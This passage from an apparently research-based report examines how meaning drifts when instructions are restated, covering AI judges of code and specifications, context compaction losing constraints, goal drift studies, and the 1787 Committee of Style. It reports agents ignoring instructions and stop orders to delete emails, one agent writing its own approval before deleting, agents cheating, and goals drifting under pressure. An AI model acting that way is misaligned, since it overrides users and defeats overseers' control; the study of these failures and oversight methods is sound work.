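Yet o3-mini missed some small, harmful changes. In one equivalent pair that it had judged correctly, the faster program contained two instructions that make parallel processes wait for each other. The researchers deleted one instruction and then the other, which let some processes read data too early or overwrite data still in use. The model accepted both faulty versions. When the researchers hinted that something was missing, it found the problem and explained it correctly. These errors resemble those of the word-overlap measures in the first section, which penalize harmless rewording but barely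 penalize a missing "not".

### Newer models on code

By October 2026, good models could almost always tell whether simple edits had changed what a short program does. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five automatic edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some edits kept the program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. Each non-equivalent version contained exactly one edit that changed the behaviour, such as swapping plus and minus. On 4,500 pairs of programs, the model Qwen3-235B gave the right verdict 99.69% of the time when the prompt included an example and told it to reason step by step, and 88.02% of the time when the prompt did neither.

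A much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 55.49%. It rejected 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but accepted only 11.64% of the equivalent ones, so the first figure alone might mislead an overseer worried about drift.

Programs that different people write independently are harder to compare. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) paired correct solutions to programming-contest problems, written in C++, Java and Python, with each other and with incorrect ones. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 97% on an older collection of small automatic edits. It accepted 80% to 85% of the equivalent pairs here, depending on the languages, and rejected 83% to 93% of the non-equivalent ones.

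It was also less accurate on harder problems. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. An overseer who tests a judge on easy examples may therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues gave 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly misjudged to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models judged 19 of the pairs correctly, and all three models failed on 24. Because the pairs were selected for o4-mini's errors, the results don't measure how often the newer models fail in general. Of the 72 failures that the researchers analysed in detail, 17 came from problems with the benchmark's labels.

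Training can improve a judge, but the gains may not carry over to every other kind of code. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), a model trained to compare Haskell programs improved a lot on EquiBench's Python pairs but little on its graphics-chip and processor pairs.

### Comparing a request with a formal text

For a formal specification, the judge has to compare the English request with the formal text written from it. Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 such pairs to test their tool, *claimcheck*. In 362 of them, the formal text is a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the rest, it states a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition in Lean or one of two similar languages, Isabelle and Rocq.

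Benchmarks of this kind usually create drift by altering a correct text. A judge can then score well by rejecting any text that looks edited, without working out what it means. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged, nearly a third of the total. For example, one rewriting rule adds "and true" to a claim, and another puts the claim in double negation. For Dafny and Lean, the Dafny verifier or Lean itself proved that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules that preserve the meaning of any statement.

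They scored judges by macro recall, the average of the share of faithful items the judge accepts and the share of drifted items it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

The simplest method is to show a model both texts and ask for a yes or no. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. On the Dafny items, the model rejected 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which the researchers had altered the request.

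*claimcheck* splits the work between two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only the formal text and translates it back into plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that translation with the request, without seeing the formal text. Both prompts include advice about differences that don't affect meaning, so the researchers also tested the single-call judge with the comparing model's list of harmless changes and likely errors.

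| Macro recall | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Single call with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| *claimcheck* | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The list accounts for 3 to 5 points of the improvement, and the two-step method adds another 4 to 6, mostly by accepting more of the faithful items. On the Lean items, *claimcheck* caught less drift than the single call with the list (88.4% compared with 95.9%).

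### Why it helps to hide the request

A model that has just read "remove the front element" may miss the wrong index in the array example from the first section, because the request influences how it reads the specification. In *claimcheck*, the model that writes the back-translation has not read the request. It described this specification's result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge noticed the conflict with the request.

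Amster and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the request to the model that writes the back-translation. The share of drifted items that *claimcheck* caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful items it accepted stayed the same or rose. This is expected if seeing the request led the model to write a back-translation that was closer to the request than the formal text was.

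Models can replace what is written with what they expect. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single numbers, symbols or steps in mathematical proofs and asked seven models to translate the proofs into Lean. One altered proof rewrote 4 as 5² instead of 2², but the Lean translation had 2². When the altered number was in the proof, about 95% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs that clearly contained either the altered or the original number had the original. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the models to correct mistakes. But a model that silently corrects a restatement while judging it would approve a meaning the restatement doesn't have.

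Hiding the formal text from the judge helped too. When the judge saw it alongside the back-translation, macro recall fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge rejected more faithful items. It may have reacted to odd but harmless features, such as double negations, that the back-translation leaves out.

*MLIRBench* (2026) uses a milder form of separation for programs, prompting one model to work out what each program does before comparing them. The model sees both programs throughout, so its reading of one can still influence its reading of the other.

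### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, using the version of *claimcheck* in which the judge also sees the formal text. These are the results for Lean, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison:

| Judge | Single call | Single call with the list | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7% | 55.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 72.8% | 82.0% |
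| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The back-translation improved the weaker judges' scores, though DeepSeek was at a disadvantage because its reasoning mode was off. Gemini's two-step score was within a point of its score from the single call with the list in all four languages, probably because it already read the formal text accurately and gained little from another model's description. The stricter version, which hides the formal text, might still have helped Gemini a little, but the researchers didn't test Gemini that way.

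The choice of judge mattered more than the method. A plain single call to Gemini scored higher than the full *claimcheck* with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every language except Dafny.

There is also evidence against the two-step method. Amster and colleagues describe an earlier comparison, from a project called Mathesis, that used DeepSeek-V3 on Lean statements written by AI models and labelled by hand. Back-translation had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a direct judge. That test used mistakes that models had really made, while nearly all the drift in the *claimcheck* benchmark came from fixed rules. In Isabelle, 92% of the drifted statements were the negation of the original, which is easy to catch. The method therefore still needs testing on the subtler errors that models make.

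Harder mathematics also lowers the scores. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 AI-written formalizations of material from graduate textbooks. CriticLean, a model trained for this kind of judging, had scored 82.6% and 86.4% on two earlier collections. On the graduate material it scored 80% for definitions and 75% for other statements. GPT-5.2 scored 86% and 80%, but Patel and colleagues had tuned its prompt using examples from the same textbooks.

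### When most restatements are faithful

The meaning had changed in about half of the Lean items in the *claimcheck* benchmark. The share may be much lower in ordinary use, in which case a larger proportion of alarms would be false.

On the Lean items, *claimcheck* caught 88.4% of the drifted texts and passed 87.4% of the faithful ones. Suppose it checked 2,000 restatements at those rates, and 1 in 20 had drifted. It would catch 88 of the 100 drifted restatements and wrongly flag 239 of the 1,900 faithful ones.

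Without any check, 5% of the accepted restatements would have drifted. The judge would cut that to about 0.7% (12 of the 1,673 it passed), but only 88 of its 327 alarms, or about 27%, would be real.

In general, if p is the share of restatements that have drifted, d is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the share of faithful ones that it wrongly rejects, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

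With d = 0.884 and f = 0.126, the results for different values of p are:

| Share of restatements that have drifted | Alarms that are real | Passed restatements that have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 11.7% |
| 1 in 4 | 70% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 0.1% |

Which row applies depends on who wrote the restatements and how hard the work was. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers checked its specifications themselves and found that about 10% required too little and roughly another 17% translated the task poorly, or about one in four in total. Someone carefully restating a short plan with small changes might do much better.

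Even a very good judge raises many false alarms when drift is rare. If 1 in 20 restatements had drifted, a judge that caught 95% of them and passed 95% of the faithful ones would be wrong in half of its alarms. Gemini 3.7 Flash's average on Lean was about 95%.

An overseer can also choose between missing more drift and checking more alarms. The single call with the list caught 95.9% of the drift in Lean but, judging from its macro recall, accepted only about 70.5% of the faithful items. If 1 in 20 restatements had drifted, it would miss 4 of the 100 drifted ones, compared with 12 for *claimcheck*, but would raise twice as many alarms. The AI judge in Mohammad and Sheikh's DriftBench test caught 63.3% of the drift and raised false alarms on 3.0% of faithful items, so it would raise far fewer alarms but miss 37 of the 100. An overseer whose agent is about to delete records might accept the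 extra alarms, while one reviewing drafts might not.

False alarms do less harm if the overseer can dismiss them quickly. *claimcheck* names the suspected discrepancy, so the overseer can look at one clause instead of rereading both texts. This works only if overseers keep reading the alarms, which may be hard when most of them are false.

### Reading ordinary language

Most plans and instructions are in ordinary language, where no verifier can supply the right answers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that an automatic audit could often detect when one agent had substituted different reasoning for another's, but could not reliably detect a change in scope. Scope changes are especially hard to distinguish from honest rewording because an agent can change "every" to "some", or alter a time range, while keeping the same conclusion and citing the same evidence.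 Changes to concrete details may be easier to detect. *IDRAAK* (2026) reports that an AI judge was good at detecting changes in technical requirements, such as a different unit or number, after seeing only six examples.

Lawyers have argued about whether AI models can be trusted to read ordinary language. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a US appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and defended the practice in a separate opinion, arguing that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to gossip magazines. In a later case about whether someone threatened with a gun was "physically restrained", he described models more cautiously, as a useful addition to dictionaries.

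The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman also favour using AI models to interpret contracts. They argue that a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) took 138 insurance cases from Waldon and colleagues' study in the previous section and asked 15 models whether each loss was covered. They phrased the question in nine ways. Some phrasings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered, and some asked whether it agreed that the person was not.

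The phrasing of the question made a large difference to the judgements. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a case produced the same judgement under all nine phrasings. GPT-4, the most stable model, did so in five of the 138 cases. For one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, asking "do you agree" that the person is not covered, instead of covered, shifted the share of "covered" judgements by 46 percentage points. Under the plainest phrasing, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to every case, apparently regardless of the details.

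The nine phrasings are a demanding test. In one, the model was asked whether it disagreed with the statement that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people too. But even without the four phrasings that caused the most trouble, the models were inconsistent in about two-thirds of cases.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with the human readers. GPT-4 came closest, but only with the plainest phrasing. Even with the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" that best fitted the human answers, it matched the majority in only 83% of cases. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one case, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint and it leaked. Her policy covered damage from an "escape of water". Only 17% of people thought this loss was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer "covered".

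These results weaken Newsom's claim that reading a great deal of text is enough to make a model a reliable guide to ordinary meaning. They are weaker evidence about current systems, because none of the models dates from after 2024 and one, GPT-2, is from 2019. The researchers chose models with little training beyond learning to predict text and, in some cases, follow instructions, because Newsom's argument relied on such models. They left out models trained to reason step by step.

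The study also doesn't compare models with the alternatives Arbel and Hoffman had in mind. Judges' intuitions can be a poor guide to how the public reads a policy. In Solan and colleagues' experiment, judges were far less likely than the public to count contaminated sand as "pollution". A model that matches the majority 83% of the time might be better than one judge's guess, but it would be unreliable if its answer changed with the wording of the question.

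An overseer can use this sensitivity as a warning. For example, the overseer can ask the judge whether the restatement permits anything that the approved text rules out, and separately whether the approved text already permits everything the restatement permits. The correct answers are always opposite, so if the judge answers "yes" to both or "no" to both, one answer is wrong.

### Stable verdicts and unstable reasons

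Repeating the same question word for word is a weaker test, but it can still expose an unreliable judge. When Sun and colleagues had o4-mini judge each of 900 program pairs three times, its answers were inconsistent on 162 of them (18%). Other judges almost always give the same answer again, which can make them look more reliable than they are.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed certain instructions, including length limits and rules about tone. Each model judged each document 90 times, with settings chosen to make its answers as repeatable as possible. On average, a model's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with each other more than 99% of the time.

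The reasons were much less consistent. Shergadwala grouped the explanations for each verdict and measured what share fell into the largest group. When the question was whether a performance review stayed within 200 words, that share averaged only 19%. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and conclude both times that the review was short enough. Since a document has only one correct word count, most of these explanations must have been wrong.

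Changing reasons aren't always a bad sign. When the models judged whether a career statement sounded "action-oriented", the largest group contained 35% of the explanations, partly because the models pointed to different words, such as "transform" and "lead", which could both be good evidence. When an instruction required particular text, such as an employee's named strength, the models usually quoted the same evidence, and the largest group often contained over 90% of the explanations. All four models are now old, but it's worth checking whether newer ones also change their reasons, because an overseer who sees only the verdicts wouldn't notice.

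A judge can also reach the right verdict without knowing what changed. In the SCRBench study, Saghatchian and colleagues asked models to identify the edit that had altered a program's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of the program pairs correctly, but it found that edit in only 54.44% of the non-equivalent pairs. It succeeded 94% of the time when the harmful edit was the only change, but only about 35% of the time when there were also four harmless edits. The strongest models did much better, and GPT-OSS-120B found the harmful edit in 97.07% of cases.

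An overseer may use the judge's explanation to correct a restatement. If the explanation identifies a harmless rewording as the error, the overseer may restore the old wording, leave the real change in place and believe the problem is solved.

The wording of a model's explanation may indicate whether it noticed a change. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined o4-mini's comments on chains of mathematical reasoning that contained an altered step. When the model caught the alteration, it tended to point to a specific failure, such as a contradiction with something earlier. When it missed the alteration, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step", which suggests it accepted the step because it sounded plausible.

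Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as a word count or an exact phrase, and saving AI judges for questions of meaning. For the record-deletion rule in the first section, a program could confirm that "seven years" and "legal hold" still appear in the restatement, but an AI judge would have to work out whether the hold prevents deletion or triggers it.

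## What happens when an instruction is restated again and again?

The judges in the last two sections compared one restatement with one text, but long projects produce chains of restatements. A request becomes a specification and then a plan, and an AI agent that works for hours may rewrite its notes dozens of times. If a judge compares each version only with the one before it, every version can pass even though the last one means something quite different from the first.

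Each restatement can be close enough to the one before it while the last is not close enough to the original. Suppose a judge compares each restatement with the previous one and accepts any change of up to six months in the record-deletion rule's age limit. Four restatements can then take the limit from seven years to five, a change the judge would have rejected if made all at once. In general, n steps that each move the meaning by at most ε can move it by as much as nε. A chain of refinements avoids this problem, as the first section explained.

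Wording can slide in the same way:

- once the manager confirms
- once the manager has agreed
- once the manager has no objection
- once the manager has had a chance to object
- once you notify the manager

Each line is close to its neighbours, but the last lets the agent delete records that the manager never agreed to delete.

A judge's mistakes also add up. In the previous section's example, 1 in 20 restatements had drifted, and about 0.7% of those that *claimcheck* passed were drifted. If errors were independent, a chain of 50 restatements that each passed such a check would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one drifted step (1 − 0.993⁵⁰). English planning law avoids the problem of small changes accumulating by comparing each change with the original permission.

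In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), AI models rephrased texts over and over. Some chains kept drifting, while others settled into a short cycle of wordings. The similarity scores compare each version only with the previous one, so a chain can look stable however far it has moved from the original. A judge that looks back only one step has the same problem. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either an original text or a version that had passed through 100 AI restatements. The paper concludes that readers may miss the changes or even prefer them.

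### How an agent loses an instruction

An AI model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents continue long sessions through compaction. When the window is nearly full, usually at 90% to 95%, the software running the agent asks the model to summarize its work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that one summary leaves out will stay out unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it written down elsewhere.

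Much of what a summary leaves out does no harm, because the agent can recover it from the files it is working on. The agent can tell from a half-written program what it is building, but not that the user told it to leave another folder alone.

Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. The first message contained three rules, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. Each time an agent compacted its context, it wrote a summary and was told to include constraints that should persist. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Some of this rise is probably because different models wrote the early and late summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out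 2.73, but Claude compacted far less often, so it wrote few of the later summaries.

Agents don't necessarily break a rule when compaction drops it. The agents that cheated in these tests began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. But an overseer looking only at results would probably not notice that the rules were gone. For the two models with large context windows that compacted regularly, compacting earlier made no measurable difference to their scores.

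The same study examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without a prohibition, though not correctly.

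Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses, with only 17% of constraints surviving one compaction on average. They placed a single constraint at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and mostly used smaller models, which cut the text to less than a hundredth of its length. In one set of sessions, a model's summaries kept 36% of the constraints in the first message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. A summary is therefore most likely to lose a condition that an overseer states only once, at the outset.

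### Twenty constraints and three summaries

In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (March 2026), Zahn and Chana measured losses over several rounds of summarizing. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project and mentioned each of 20 constraints only once. One constraint was to use Python 3.11, not 3.12, and another set the retry limit at seven instead of the usual three. An AI model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized the result, for three rounds in all. The table shows the average of five runs.

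| Rounds | Total compression | Intact | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

If every constraint had the same chance s of surviving each round, regardless of earlier rounds, then s³ = 0.46 and s is about 0.77. At that rate, about 8% of the constraints would be left after ten rounds.

The real losses were less regular. Of the constraints still intact at the start of each round, 91% stayed intact in the first, 68% in the second (62 ÷ 91) and 74% in the third (46 ÷ 62). The compression also increased, so the rounds were not repeats of the same test. The losses may not be independent either. A summary that drops a whole topic loses several constraints together, and one that gives the constraints their own section may protect them all in later rounds.

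Some constraints may also be easier to lose than others. Suppose 40% of them were safe in every round and the rest each had a 46% chance of surviving each round. After three rounds, 46% would again be left, but after ten rounds the figure would be 40%, not the 8% expected if all constraints were equally easy to lose. This pattern doesn't fit the first round either, when 91% survived. Three rounds with one invented conversation are too few to predict what happens after thirty.

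Zahn and Chana chose constraints that differed from common practice, so an agent that has lost one will tend to follow the usual practice, and its work will look normal. They report that the model carried on with no sign of doubt. In a separate test, they asked for 20 individual facts after a single, more severe compression. The model answered eight correctly and responded that it didn't have the other 12. Asking an agent to state its constraints before an important step might therefore reveal a loss, but an overseer who doesn't suspect one has little reason to ask.

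### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting messages anyway. Her screenshot shows a command with the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she told the agent three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, after the same setup had worked well for weeks on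 a test inbox.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her account is the only evidence for this cause, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. She had some doubts. When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but "Maybe I missed something", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones.

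The story itself changed in the retelling. Fortune (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona said the agent had "deleted her entire inbox", without mentioning the cut-off date or the keep list.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave an agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction to suggest deletions but wait for permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told it to keep going, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

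The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped that instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so these percentages are rough. They make Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar split with seven other models, using rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when the summary kept it. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%.

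### Drift while the instruction is still in view

Agents can also depart from an instruction that is still in place. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The agent had a standing instruction, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to change goals.

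The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its goal without any pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximize profits and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimize emissions. A more forceful instruction, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

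Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, many continued in its direction. Their instructions still stated the correct goal, but they also had a long record of an agent pursuing the other one. The record was in effect a second version of the instruction, expressed in actions, and the models sometimes followed it instead of the written one.

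Some models identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In one test, the agent had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profits. Several models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable companies but kept the low-emission shares their predecessor had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift inherited from a predecessor. A smaller test, in which agents ranked patients in an emergency room, suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

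A third line of work suggests that drift stops growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave three small or medium-sized models a goal and followed them over short conversations, of eight turns in one of the two tasks. At each turn they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

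D = Σ q log(q/p),

where q is the tested model's probability for a word, p is GPT-4.1's, and the sum covers all possible words. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

The divergence, D, fluctuated around a level instead of climbing. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line, change = a + bD, to the changes in D from one turn to the next. The level is the value of D at which the expected change is zero, which is −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminders of the goal lowered this to 17.6, but for Llama-3.1-70B the level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model.

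Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force pulling the model back towards its usual level. But random scores with a fixed average would also give a negative b, because a high score is usually followed by a lower one. Their b would be about −1, and three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of that. The results are good evidence that divergence didn't build up over a few turns, but weak evidence of a restoring force. A steady level also doesn't mean that the model is following its instructions, because a model that broke the same rule at every turn could have stable drift.

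These studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Zahn and Chana measured whether the words of an instruction survive repeated summarizing. Arike, Menon and their colleagues measured whether an agent acts on words it can still see, under pressure or after a bad example. Dongre and colleagues measured how far one model's wording departs from another's when both have the whole conversation. Drift may well level off when the whole conversation is available and still get worse with each compaction, because an agent can't return to an instruction that compaction has removed.

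### Keeping the original and comparing with it

The simplest remedy is not to summarize the approved text. Chen's software stored the rule separately and put it back, word for word, after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the rule took up only about 47 tokens.

Repeating an instruction doesn't always make an agent follow it again. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. The summaries may have contributed, since at least one had redescribed the job as deleting unwanted mail, which left the agent with both the repeated instruction and a description of a different task.

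Deciding what to store is easy when the overseer has approved a single document, but harder when conditions come up in passing during a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a separate register, which the software attached to every summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the agent's answers complied with them 93% to 96% of the time. But each entry is a one-sentence rewording with a short quotation from the user, so the register is also a restatement and can drift. Storing the user's whole message beside each entry would let a judge check the rewording.

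Keeping a copy of the original instruction isn't enough if nobody consults it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agents where to find it. This did not improve the agents' scores, but the test didn't measure whether it helped them follow the rules.

A judge can check every new version against the stored original. If it tolerates a difference of six months, the age limit in the deletion rule can then never move by more than six months in total. If the judge overlooks a missing condition once, it can still catch the mistake at the next check. It couldn't do this by comparing neighbouring versions, because the version without the condition would become the next baseline. The later check helps less if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

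Salle and colleagues' measurements show that such a check is feasible for a short list of rules. Their AI judge read the original task and one summary at a time, and reported which of the three rules were missing. A person labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed closely. Agreement was 0.80 to 0.96 for the three rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked as present a rule that the person considered missing, so its errors were mostly false acceptances.

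The baseline has to change when the overseer approves a real change of plan, or the judge will flag that change in every later version. But it shouldn't change when the judge accepts a summary, because the judge would then compare the next version with the summary instead of the text that the overseer approved.

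## What if the restater gains from a change of meaning?

Most of the restaters described so far had nothing to gain from a change of meaning. New Zealand's drafters wanted to preserve the tax law, and their mistakes sometimes helped taxpayers and sometimes hurt them. A restater with an interest in the outcome can choose which changes to make, and will benefit most from those that readers are likely to miss. Scholars disagree about whether this happened to the US Constitution.

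### Three days in September 1787

On 8 September 1787, after more than three months of debate, the delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia elected five members to "revise the style of and arrange" the articles they had agreed on. The Committee of Style, as it became known, consisted of William Samuel Johnson, Alexander Hamilton, Rufus King, James Madison and Gouverneur Morris. They gave the drafting to Morris, who had spoken more often than any other delegate and had lost many of the votes he cared about.

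Morris wrote his draft in three days. The draft turned 23 articles into seven, according to the National Constitution Center's *Committee of Style Report*. The committee presented it on 12 September, and the Convention approved it on 15 September after making a few changes.

Treanor (2021), in *The Case of the Dishonest Scrivener*, compared the draft with the articles the committee had received. He found fifteen changes of substance and argues that Morris made them deliberately, mostly to win back what he had lost in debate. Morris wanted a strong national government, president and judiciary, more protection for property, and less power for slave states and new western states. Four of the changes show how small the differences could be.

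| Subject | Articles already agreed | Committee's draft | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impeachment | "other high crimes and misdemeanors against the United States" | "other high crimes and misdemeanors" | Congress can remove a president for acts unconnected with the office |
| Members of the House | "Every Member" shall be at least 25, and so on | "No person shall be a representative who shall not have attained" that age, and so on | Congress can add other requirements, such as owning property |
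| Census | A number "taken in such manner as the said Legislature shall direct" | An "actual enumeration", made as Congress directs | Congress can't rely on estimates |
| Taxes | Power to collect taxes, to pay the debts and provide for the "general welfare" | The same words, with a semicolon after the list of taxes | Congress can pass any law for the general welfare, not just tax for it |

On these readings, the census clause became stronger, because it ruled out a method that the agreed text had permitted. The other three clauses became weaker, because they let Congress do more. But each new version can also be read to mean the same as the old one. Treanor thinks Morris intended this ambiguity, since a wording that plainly reversed a vote would have caused an argument.

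### The comma and the semicolon

The signed Constitution has a comma in place of the semicolon. In 1798 Albert Gallatin, a congressman who had not been at the Convention, offered an explanation. He claimed that a committee member from Pennsylvania had tried to turn the words about the general welfare into a separate power, and that a delegate from Connecticut, since dead, had discovered the "trick". Morris was the only Pennsylvanian on the committee, and historians identify the Connecticut delegate as Roger Sherman.

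Morris did hold the view the semicolon would have supported. Shortly before the committee began work, he told three other delegates that the clause already gave Congress the power to build piers. Madison later dismissed the semicolon as a mistake by the writer or printer, but he had served on the committee and had his own reputation to protect.

Schwartz (2022), in *Framing the Framer*, doubts almost every part of the story. Gallatin didn't name his source, and he described a separate paragraph, not a semicolon. The delegates had heard the original clause read aloud, so they had probably never approved a comma. The semicolon version was the first they saw in print, and they voted for it. Someone then changed the semicolon to a comma in the copy prepared for signing.

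Schwartz suggests that if anyone used punctuation to reverse a lost vote, it was more likely Sherman, who had proposed an express limit on the taxing power and lost by ten states to one. But Schwartz doesn't think the punctuation matters much, because the clause can be read both ways with either mark.

### Did Morris do it on purpose?

Treanor cites two letters in which Morris describes choosing words to avoid opposition. In 1803 Morris wrote that he had worded a clause on territories to keep newly acquired land from becoming states, and that plainer wording would have met strong resistance. In 1814 he wrote that, on the judiciary, he had needed to "select phrases, which expressing my own notions would not alarm others".

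The letters are weaker evidence than they seem. Morris had proposed the territories clause openly on the Convention floor before the committee existed. In the 1814 letter, he admits to one passage and claims that he made the rest of the draft as clear as he could.

The remaining evidence is that nearly all the changes suit Morris's known views. If he had simply been careless, some should have worked against him. But Treanor's fifteen changes are not a fair sample, because he set aside other rewordings in which he found no sign of an intended change. The count also depends on judgement, and Treanor put it at twelve in an earlier summary, SCOTUSblog's *The Framer's intent* (2019). A better test would be to have readers who knew nothing about Morris list every change of meaning, and only then count how many favoured his side.

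Schwartz agrees that the draft favoured a strong national government but finds the evidence of dishonesty "too thin and speculative". He argues that a dishonest change would have to alter the meaning, reverse a vote that Morris had lost, go against the wishes of the majority and escape notice. He concludes that none of the fifteen changes meets all four conditions.

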